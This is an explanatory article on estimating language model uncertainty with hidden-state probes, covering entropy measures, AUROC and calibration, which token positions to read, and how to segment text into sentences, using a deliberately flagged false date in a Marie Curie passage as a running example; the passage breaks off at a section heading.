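# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states at sentence boundaries

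## What is a hidden-state probe, and what does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely part of a language model's output is to be wrong, using the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce fluent sentences that are false, a failure that researchers call hallucination. One way to catch it is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, but this takes five to ten times as much computation, according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024). A probe doesn't need extra answers because it calculates a score from one vector that the model has already computed, often the one at the last token of a sentence.

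Computing the score is easy. Saying what it measures is harder, because researchers use the word "uncertainty" for several different quantities. Suppose that a language model has written this passage:

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1910.

All of it is true except the last date. Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911.

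### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. A hidden state is the vector that one layer outputs for one token. Kossen and colleagues write it as h, with indices l for the layer and p for the token's position, and use d for how many numbers it contains. OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, two Meta models used in the early experiments, both have 32 layers and a d of 4,096.

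The full stop after "1910" therefore has 32 hidden states, one per layer, and each can carry information from anything earlier in the passage. Later text cannot affect earlier hidden states, so those at "Warsaw" do not depend on the date two sentences later.

To produce text, the model converts the last layer's vector at the current token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens, which makes the answers vary more.

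### The probe

The simplest probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number. The product w · h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and p depends only on how far h lies along it.

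Training uses hidden states with labels, for example y = 1 where the text is wrong and y = 0 where it is right. An optimiser adjusts w and b to lower the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], a penalty that grows steeply as p approaches the wrong label. If h has 4,096 entries, the optimiser fits 4,097 numbers. The language model's billions of weights stay frozen, and the probe does not change the text the model produces. Many researchers instead train the probe to estimate the probability that an answer is right, in which case 1 − p is the error score.

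Labels can also be fractions. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a model 32 times on each of several thousand questions, such as what the common name of *Sciurus carolinensis* is (the eastern gray squirrel), and counted the correct answers. Their probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the question. If the model answers correctly in 47% of the runs, the probe should output 0.47. Kossen and colleagues instead trained their probes to predict disagreement among samples, a label that doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

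The approach goes back to two works. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested two measures of a model's self-assessment. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the "true" option. For P(IK), short for "I know", they added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of 30 sampled answers would be correct. They took this score at the last token of the question, as later researchers do with probes, but they retrained the whole language model along with the new output. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did not retrain the language model. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed them to the model one at a time and trained a small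 non-linear network on the hidden state at the final word. On topics absent from training, the network classified 71% of sentences correctly with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, each at its best layer. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, accuracy fell to 64% at best, or 71% after they tuned the cut-off on some of those sentences. Other researchers then found that linear classifiers were enough, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts, though many of the early ones failed on new kinds of statement. By 2026 the linear probe had become a common default. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to a probe and found that raw hidden states were hard to beat when training and test data matched, but much weaker when they did not.

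### Four meanings of uncertainty

Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one point in the text. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in bits:

H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and P(w) is the probability of w given the text so far. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If two tokens share it equally, H is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats with the natural logarithm. Averaging H over the tokens of a sentence gives one number for the sentence and takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

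Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw several answers to one question, ten in most of their experiments. A second language model checks which answers entail each other, and two answers go into the same group if the entailment holds in both directions. The entropy of the groups is

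SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C. Farquhar and colleagues compute p(C) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group, or, in a "discrete" variant that performed about as well, from the share of samples that fall into it.

For the date in the Curie passage, imagine that someone has the model write the third sentence 20 times from the same starting point. Four of these invented samples mention no date, seven give 1910, six give 1911 and three give 1912. Silent samples are a real nuisance. Farquhar and colleagues ran into them with biographies, where one resampled sentence may deal with the person's family and the next with their profession, and they got round it by writing a separate question for each claim. With the four silent samples left out, 16 remain:

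SE = −(7/16) ln(7/16) − (6/16) ln(6/16) − (3/16) ln(3/16) ≈ 0.36 + 0.37 + 0.31 ≈ 1.04 nats

Three equally common dates would give ln 3, or about 1.10, so these samples disagree almost as much as three answers can. Counting samples that give no date as a fourth answer would raise the figure to 1.34. Some researchers also divide by the logarithm of the number of samples to compare runs of different sizes, as in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026). Here that gives 0.38.

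The 1.04 nats measure the spread of possible dates, and would be the same if the model had written the correct date, 1911, in the passage.

The probability that a statement is correct concerns the world outside the model. The claim about 1910 is false, so a probability such as 0.3 can only reflect the incomplete knowledge of a predictor. It means that about 30% of the many statements to which the predictor assigns 0.3 should turn out to be true. The model answered 1910 in 7 of 16 samples, but that share, 0.44, would be such a probability only if the model's sampling frequencies happened to match how often its answers are right.

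Stated confidence is text the model generates about how sure it is. The model might say "95%" or "fairly sure" when a user asks, or include "probably" or "I think" without being asked. The Curie passage contains no hedges.

### AUROC, calibration and the risk–coverage curve

Comparing these quantities with the facts takes some way of grading a score. The commonest is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say that a probe scores five claims, of which two are wrong, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three are right, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right claim. The 0.8 beats all three right claims. The 0.4 beats two of them and loses to the 0.6. Five pairs out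 of six are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims that score around 0.8 are wrong. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of errors in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. With all five claims in one bin, the average score is 0.44 and the share of errors is 0.40, so the gap is 0.04. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but increases the gap to 0.18. Binning varies between papers, so their results are only roughly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, while Srey and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of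 equal width.

A risk–coverage curve shows how useful a score is to someone who can discard doubtful items. Coverage is the share of items kept, starting from the least uncertain, and risk is the share of kept items that are wrong. For the same five claims, keeping the two with the lowest scores gives 40% coverage and no errors. Adding the third, the wrong claim that scored 0.4, raises the risk to one in three. At full coverage, the risk is two in five. Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy on the remaining answers instead of risk, and summarize the curve by the area under it. Unlike AUROC, this area depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any answers are discarded.

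### How the four quantities come apart

Next-token entropy and semantic entropy differ whenever there are many ways to say the same thing. Asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence, which gives high token entropy but zero semantic entropy. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, uncertainty about phrasing raises the average token entropy just as uncertainty about the answer does. The average can also hide real disagreement about the answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), token entropy was near zero at most steps and spiked at a few. If the third Curie sentence has 18 tokens and only the date is in doubt, with the same 1.04 nats of entropy as the samples, the average is about 0.06 nats per token.

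Token probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. After the words "Marie Curie was", a model could continue with "born", "a" or "the", and each could begin a true sentence, so high entropy there doesn't mean the model is about to make an error. Azaria and Mitchell give examples using the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The false sentence is shorter and uses more common words. Their classifier gave the true sentence 0.90 and the false one 0.03, but they picked these examples themselves, and a few such pairs can only illustrate the problem.

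A model's stated confidence may not match either kind of entropy. The model that wrote the Curie passage might well answer "95%" when asked about the date, even though its token probabilities and its samples are both split across three years. Rewording the question may change that percentage without changing any probability the model computed for the passage. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token-based confidence on eight classification tasks and with semantic entropy on two generation tasks, across 30 models. For individual items, the association was weak on average but stronger for easier items. Small models do especially badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,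 whether or not they are correct. Linear probes on the same items reach AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

How well a model's stated confidence matches its actual correctness depends on the measure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model on questions about future events. The model's stated probabilities and a probe on its hidden states ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. But forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, and those it put at 0.75 only 44%. The calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the probes were better at ranking too, with AUROCs 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that a probe also ranks better.

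For probes, the most important gap is between semantic entropy and correctness. On average, answers are more likely to be correct when semantic entropy is low. Over 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC for predicting correctness of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a linear probe on the final hidden state. The probe had only 400 training examples per dataset, so its score might have been higher with more data. Semantic entropy did well because many of the models' errors were wrong answers that change with the random seed, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. The invented Curie samples fit that description. They also include the right answer, which is common in practice. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, nine models put at least a fifth of the probability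 on the correct concept in between 16% and 47% of their wrong outputs.

A model can also make the same error in every sample. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that, when asked to divide a third by a half, divided 3 by 0.5 every time. The reference answer was two-thirds, and the semantic entropy was 0.0. If all 16 Curie samples had given 1910, the entropy of the date would also be zero, and the date would still be wrong. Farquhar, quoted by the University of Oxford (2024), said that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. It can also raise a false alarm when the answers are correct. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method put them in separate groups.

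*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers whose samples all agree are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, and found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages semantic entropy because it used five samples per question at a fairly low temperature, which left little room for the samples to differ.

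Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these cases. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 sampled answers matched it in meaning. On science questions, as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly while other errors became much rarer. If that trend holds for larger models, disagreement between samples will detect a shrinking share of errors. The researchers also tested how well each method separates right answers from each kind of error. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others. The low scores follow almost from the definition, because self-consistent errors have no disagreement to measure.

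A hidden state can help to separate true from false answers even when resampling shows no disagreement, though less reliably than when it does. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the answer. On self-consistent errors, these probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. On errors that vary across samples, the same-dataset probes scored 0.86 to 0.96.

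## Why read the model at the end of a sentence?

Tan and colleagues took their hidden states from the last token of each answer. This is the usual choice because later text cannot affect earlier hidden states. In the sentence "She won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1910", a probe at "Chemistry" might estimate the risk of a wrong date, but it could not distinguish a wrong date from the right one.

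The date first affects the hidden states at "1910". The full stop adds only the information that the sentence is over, which can matter because "in 1910" might have continued with "or 1911, depending on the source", a different claim. The full stop is therefore the first position whose hidden state can depend on the whole sentence.

Nothing guarantees that the hidden state at the full stop contains an assessment of the finished sentence. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and this hidden state is used to predict whatever comes after the full stop, perhaps "Her" or a line break. That doesn't require an assessment of the sentence, or even a summary of it, because later tokens can attend directly to earlier ones such as "1910".

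*Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an early open model, also carries information about tokens more than one step ahead. In a sentence about Marty McFly, the hidden state at the word "from" already carried information about the upcoming phrase "Back to the Future". Hidden states don't simply accumulate everything that came before, however. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained probes to recover nearby tokens from one hidden state in two Llama models. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", information about the preceding tokens and even the current one tended to disappear. Other kinds of token did not show this effect, so it is not evidence against reading the hidden state at full stops in particular.

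### Information at punctuation marks

Two studies from 2023 suggest that language models gather information at punctuation. According to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that punctuation marks collect information about sentiment. Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped hidden states between true and false statements and found that a swap at the closing full stop, among other places, changed the model's judgement of whether a statement was true.

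Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from each token. They combined one token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector, e, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score for token i is the reconstruction loss:

C = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e)

Here w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before token i, and a low C means that they are easy to recover. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest losses, while nouns had some of the highest. This held for every model tested, including several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama. The result is a reason to read the model at a full stop rather than at a noun, but it doesn't favour a full stop over a "the" in the middle of a sentence. Also, even if the words "in 1910" can be recovered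 from a vector, the vector may not contain any information about whether they are true.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from the input of four models. Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Deleting common function words lowered MMLU accuracy more, by 3.0 to 6.5 points. Text without these tokens is harder for anyone to follow, so the researchers also had GPT-4o delete only those it judged unnecessary to the meaning. MMLU accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The models evidently use these tokens, but perhaps only to work out sentence structure, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the hidden states store.

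Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set selected hidden states to zero. Punctuation counted as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the hidden states at the full stops and question mark. It counted as sufficient if accuracy held up when they zeroed all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

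The GPT-2 result depends largely on the question mark. In the last five layers, accuracy stayed high when the question mark was the only token left and collapsed when it was the only one missing. But the question mark ends these puzzles, where the model has to produce its answer, so the relevant information would probably gather at that position whatever the symbol was. The full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient in any of them.

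In a second experiment, which tests full stops more directly, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. At layer 4, DeepSeek's answers matched the sentence the new state came from about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. Swapping the sentence's words instead had a large effect in the earliest layers, but most of that effect was gone by about layer 4, as one would expect if the information had moved from the words to the full stop. The full-stop swap had hardly any effect on Gemma.

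So we can't safely assume that a new model gathers information at full stops, particularly since all this evidence comes from three models with special training on puzzles. Gemma's result doesn't rule out a useful probe, because a probe can also pick up information that the model computes but doesn't use, which interventions would miss.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, without any special training, processes ordinary English stories. Local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring hidden states vary, was highest at the last word of a sentence. The path from one word's hidden state to the next was also straightest there, and the largest jump between consecutive words came immediately afterwards, as the next sentence began. Knowing whether a word ended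 a sentence helped predict the dimension and the straightness far more than it helped predict surprisal, the negative log probability of the word. The sentence boundary thus affects hidden states in ways that barely show in the model's output probabilities. But the researchers averaged each full stop into the word before it, so their results can't separate the effect of the full stop from that of the word, and they had no labels for true and false statements.

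### Which position works best?

A probe needs the least compute at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls this the to-be-generated setting. All 20 invented samples of the third Curie sentence start from the same hidden state, so a probe there would have to give 1910 and 1911 the same score. It can estimate how often the model will be right, as the probe of Teplica and colleagues does, but not whether a particular answer is right.

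In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes at positions from the end of the question to the end of the answer. The signal was strong immediately after the question and strongest at the words that state the answer. It rose again towards the end of the text, but not as high. Probes worked best at the last token of the exact answer, and about as well at the token right after it.

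In the Curie sentence, the exact answer is "1910" and the next token is the full stop. If the model had written "In 1910, she won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry", the full stop would come long after the error, and a probe there would work only if the model had carried the relevant information forward. Reading at the exact answer avoids that problem, but the answer has to be located first. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o for this and reports 96.62% accuracy. That is good enough for questions with one short answer, but a sentence from a biography may contain several facts and no single answer.

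*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to fixed positions because nobody knows in advance which token will be informative. In one of its examples, last-token probes assign confident verdicts to words such as "the" and "of" before the statement has claimed anything. A probe trained on sentence ends may therefore produce meaningless scores if applied to every token. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) lets the detector choose the tokens. On two sets of trivia and reading questions, this beat the first generated token by 6% on average, the second-to-last by 4% and the last by 2%. The last token was the best fixed position in every setting, and adaptive selection brought only a small gain over it.

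Averaging the hidden states of all tokens usually does worse than using only the last token's hidden state. Most tokens in the Curie sentence come before the date and cannot reflect it, so they dilute the average. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), the last token beat the average on all four models, by 0.04 to 0.24 in AUROC. By contrast, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) argues that models spread meaning over the tokens they generate instead of holding it in one hidden state. However, it measures how closely hidden states align with reference representations, not whether answers are correct.

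Another option is to take the highest score over all tokens, and how well this works depends on how the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found it worse than using the last token in every case, but its directions represented general concepts rather than correctness, and the researchers fitted them only at the last token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains its probe on every token, with extra weight on those inside named entities, and scores each entity by the highest score among its tokens.

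*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing sentence ends. It compares the last token of an answer's first sentence with the last token of the whole answer, on five question-answering datasets. The table shows average AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It also includes semantic entropy and predictive entropy, which don't use a probe. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of sampled answers without grouping them by meaning.

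| Method | Llama, whole answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

The probe gained 0.15 on Llama but only 0.016 on Mistral. Mistral typically stopped after one sentence, so the end of the first sentence was usually close to the end of the answer. Llama often kept going until it reached the 30-token limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, it answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated itself until the limit. Semantic entropy improved even more on Llama, by 0.218, although it doesn't read hidden states. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding the rambling rather than from the full stop itself. The labels could also matter.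 One Llama answer began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes", so whether it counts as correct may depend on where it is cut.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the full stop. A direct test would label every sentence in running text and train separate probes on the last word, the full stop and the first word of the next sentence, keeping everything else the same. No such test appears to have been published. The evidence suggests that probes work better at the end of an answer than at most other fixed positions, and better still on the words that state the answer, but it is unknown whether they work better on a full stop than on the word before it.

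### Reading the whole sequence

A detector can also use every token in order. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that signs of an error may appear at one word and fade by the end. For example, their measure of dispersion spikes at "Portugal" in the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde).

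For each token, they take the hidden states from all layers and measure how much these differ from one another. One of the measures is circular variance:

c = 1 − ‖(ĥ₀ + ĥ₁ + … + ĥ_L) / (L + 1)‖

Each ĥ is one layer's hidden state scaled to length 1, with the input embedding as layer 0, and the double bars give the length of the average vector. If all the vectors point the same way, c is 0. Two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71, so c is 0.29. The researchers also compute the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread, and the next-token entropy. A small transformer then takes c, these two numbers and a compressed version of the hidden states for every token, and outputs a single score for the answer.

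Across three language models and a range of question-answering and fact-checking datasets, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best competing method. On Llama 3.2 3B, it reached 0.795, compared with 0.747 for a last-token probe of the kind Azaria and Mitchell introduced. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.809, compared with 0.767 for the probe.

The extra tokens account for only part of that gain. When Srey and colleagues gave their transformer only Ministral 8B's hidden states for all tokens, it scored 0.755, slightly better than the last-token probe. The three dispersion and entropy numbers alone scored 0.763, and the full method scored 0.781. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network, an older design for sequences, lowered the full method's score to 0.738. Someone who already has a last-token probe may gain more from better features than from reading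 more positions.

Giving a whole sequence one score is also much easier than scoring each token. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried to identify which tokens were wrong. A linear probe on hidden states reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57, and a recurrent network that processed those states in order reached 0.63 to 0.64. The paper cites an AUROC of about 0.87 for detectors that grade whole responses.

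### In-place reading and re-encoding

There are two ways to get a hidden state for the end of a sentence. In-place reading takes it from the full text, after the model has processed the question and all earlier sentences. A program can save the vector as the model writes, or run the prompt and finished answer through the model again. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of questions in mixed Hindi and English, reruns the text this way, which takes only one pass for all the sentences in an answer. Re-encoding feeds the sentence alone to a model and takes the last hidden state, as Azaria and Mitchell did with their true and false sentences.

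The third Curie sentence would make a poor input for re-encoding because nothing in it identifies "She". A second language model can first rewrite it as "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1910", though this requires another call and occasionally introduces a mistake. The probe then receives the same vector for the same claim wherever it appeared. Re-encoding also works for text from commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable, because a different model can process the claim.

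But a claim on its own omits context that may decide whether it is acceptable. If a user asks for a summary of a document, the same sentence can be faithful to one document and unfaithful to another, and only a hidden state computed with the document in context can distinguish the two cases. The in-place hidden state may also reflect how the model arrived at the date. Just before writing "1910", the model computed probabilities for 1910, 1911 and 1912, and the full stop can attend to that position. Re-encoding keeps some of this information, because the model computes probabilities for the year again as it processes the rewritten claim, but they may differ without the earlier sentences.

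The context can also mislead an in-place probe. The hidden state may carry the topic, the style of the question or the length of the answer so far, and a probe can learn to rely on these if they happen to correlate with errors in its training data. An earlier mistake can also make a repeated one look right. If the passage had already given 1910 as the date of the chemistry prize, a second mention would fit its context, while the same claim read in isolation would not have that support.

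### Full stops that are hard to find

Locating the last token of a sentence takes some care because tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can merge a full stop and the one or two line breaks after it into a single token. A program that searches only for the plain full-stop token will then miss the last sentence of a paragraph. If it also accepts the merged token, the probe receives a vector that also marks the end of the paragraph and helps the model predict how the next one starts. Re-encoding the sentence on its own would normally produce a plain full stop instead, so a probe trained on vectors from one method may not work on vectors from the other.

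Closing quotation marks cause similar trouble. They follow the full stop in American usage, sometimes as a separate token and sometimes merged with it. Finding the last character of the segment and taking whichever token contains it is safer than searching for a particular token. Many tokenisers can output which characters each token covers, and He and colleagues used this to match tokens to words. The training data should contain the same mix of endings as the text the probe will run on.

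Headings and list items often have no full stop, and a length limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence, as happened to many of the Llama answers that Wang and colleagues collected. If the last available token is used instead, a probe trained on full stops may receive the hidden state of an ordinary noun. The alternative is to append a full stop and run the model for one more token. This produces a hidden state at a full stop, but for a sentence that the model had not finished.

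Finally, papers that report results for the "last token" may not mean the same token. Chat models usually end a reply with a special marker that users don't see, so the full stop is the second-last token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* has a setting for the second-last token, while *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* uses the last token that isn't padding (filler added to make texts in a batch equally long).

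## How should the text be cut into segments?

To get a single score for an answer, a probe can read the hidden state at the answer's last token. Scoring parts of the answer requires a rule for where each part ends, which determines which token the probe reads and which text its score applies to. The table shows four ways to cut the Curie passage. For the windows, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token. The last row shows one possible list of claims.

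| Method | Segments |
|---|---|
| Sentences | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. / She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. / She won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1910. |
| Ten-token windows | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She shared the / 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri / Becquerel. She won a second Nobel Prize, in / Chemistry, in 1910. |
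| Stopword rules | Marie Curie / was born / in Warsaw. / She shared / the 1903 Nobel Prize / in Physics / with Pierre Curie / and Henri Becquerel. / She won a second Nobel Prize / , in Chemistry / , in 1910. |
| Claims from a language model | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. / Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. / She shared it with Pierre Curie. / She shared it with Henri Becquerel. / Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize. / Her second Nobel Prize was in Chemistry. / She won her second Nobel Prize in 1910. |

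In every row, exactly one segment contains the false date, so the same text has 33% wrong segments when split into sentences but 9% when split by stopword rules. This alone makes error rates hard to compare across papers that segment text differently.

### Sentences

The simplest rule ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. It takes almost no compute, works while the model is writing and is usually right. *Adaptive Sentence Boundary Disambiguation* (Palmer and Hearst, 1994) cites a count of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, in which about 90% of full stops ended a sentence. Nearly all the others belonged to abbreviations.

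If the Curie passage began "Dr. Curie was born in Warsaw", the rule would put a false boundary after "Dr.", where a probe would return a meaningless score. With in-place reading, the score at the end of the sentence would stay the same, because moving a boundary doesn't change any hidden state, but an average over all segments would include the score after "Dr." False boundaries do more harm with re-encoding, because the model processes each piece separately and never receives the whole claim. A rule that cuts at every full stop followed by a space would split one of Palmer and Hearst's examples, "The group included Dr. J.M. Freeman and T. Boone Pickens Jr.", into "The group included Dr.", "J.M.", "Freeman and T." and "Boone Pickens Jr."

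A list of abbreviations fixes many of these cases, but some depend on what comes next. In "It was due Friday by 5 p.m. Saturday would be too late", a sentence ends at "p.m.", while in "She has an appointment at 5 p.m. Saturday to get her car fixed", it continues. Palmer and Hearst trained a small neural network on the likely parts of speech of the three tokens on each side of a punctuation mark. It correctly classified 98.5% of 27,294 marks in *Wall Street Journal* text. Of its 409 errors, 37.6% were false boundaries inside a title or name, such as "Dr. Carpenter", and 22.5% were missed boundaries after abbreviations such as "Inc." A missed boundary is worse for a probe than a false one, because one of the two sentences gets no score of its own.

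During generation, a splitter like this runs three tokens behind the model. The program can store the hidden state at each possible boundary until the splitter decides, so the only drawback is a short delay.

Punctuation is less helpful for finding sentence boundaries in speech transcripts, song lyrics or carelessly typed text. *Where's the Point?* (2023) and *Segment Any Text* (2024), which covers 85 languages, train neural splitters for such text, partly by corrupting the punctuation in the training examples. Using one of these splitters means running another model, and some of the boundaries it finds have no full stop whose hidden state the probe could read. *Where's the Point?* also notes that a splitter working on tokens can place boundaries only where a token ends. A hidden-state probe has the same limitation with any splitter, because each hidden state corresponds to a whole token.

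Simple rules may be enough to segment ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues used a small rule-based scanner to find the end of the first sentence in each response. They chose this position because it is easier to find than the exact answer token, and models often state the answer in their first sentence.

Even with a perfect sentence splitter, one score can cover several claims. The second Curie sentence names a prize, a year and two people who shared it. If the model had written 1904, the whole sentence would count as wrong, and a high score at its full stop would not show which part to check. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) raises this objection to SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence by comparing it with resampled answers. The paper's own detector looks for the token where an error begins and the tokens that continue it.

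### Windows and named entities

Fixed windows only require counting tokens, so they work during generation in any language and add almost no computation, but their boundaries ignore the content. In the table, the first three windows end at "the", "Henri" and "in", where a last-token probe would read the hidden state partway through a claim. The third window ends just before "Chemistry", so its score could not reflect the field or date of the second prize.

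Another option is to score only named entities, such as people, places and dates. A small tagging model can find "Warsaw", "Pierre Curie" and "1910" with little compute. During generation, it needs at least one more token after an entity to confirm that the entity is complete, because "Pierre" could be the whole name until "Curie" follows. Scoring only entities suits the Curie passage, where the error is a date. But in "Marie Curie declined the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", all the entities are correct and the error is in the verb.

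### Stopword rules

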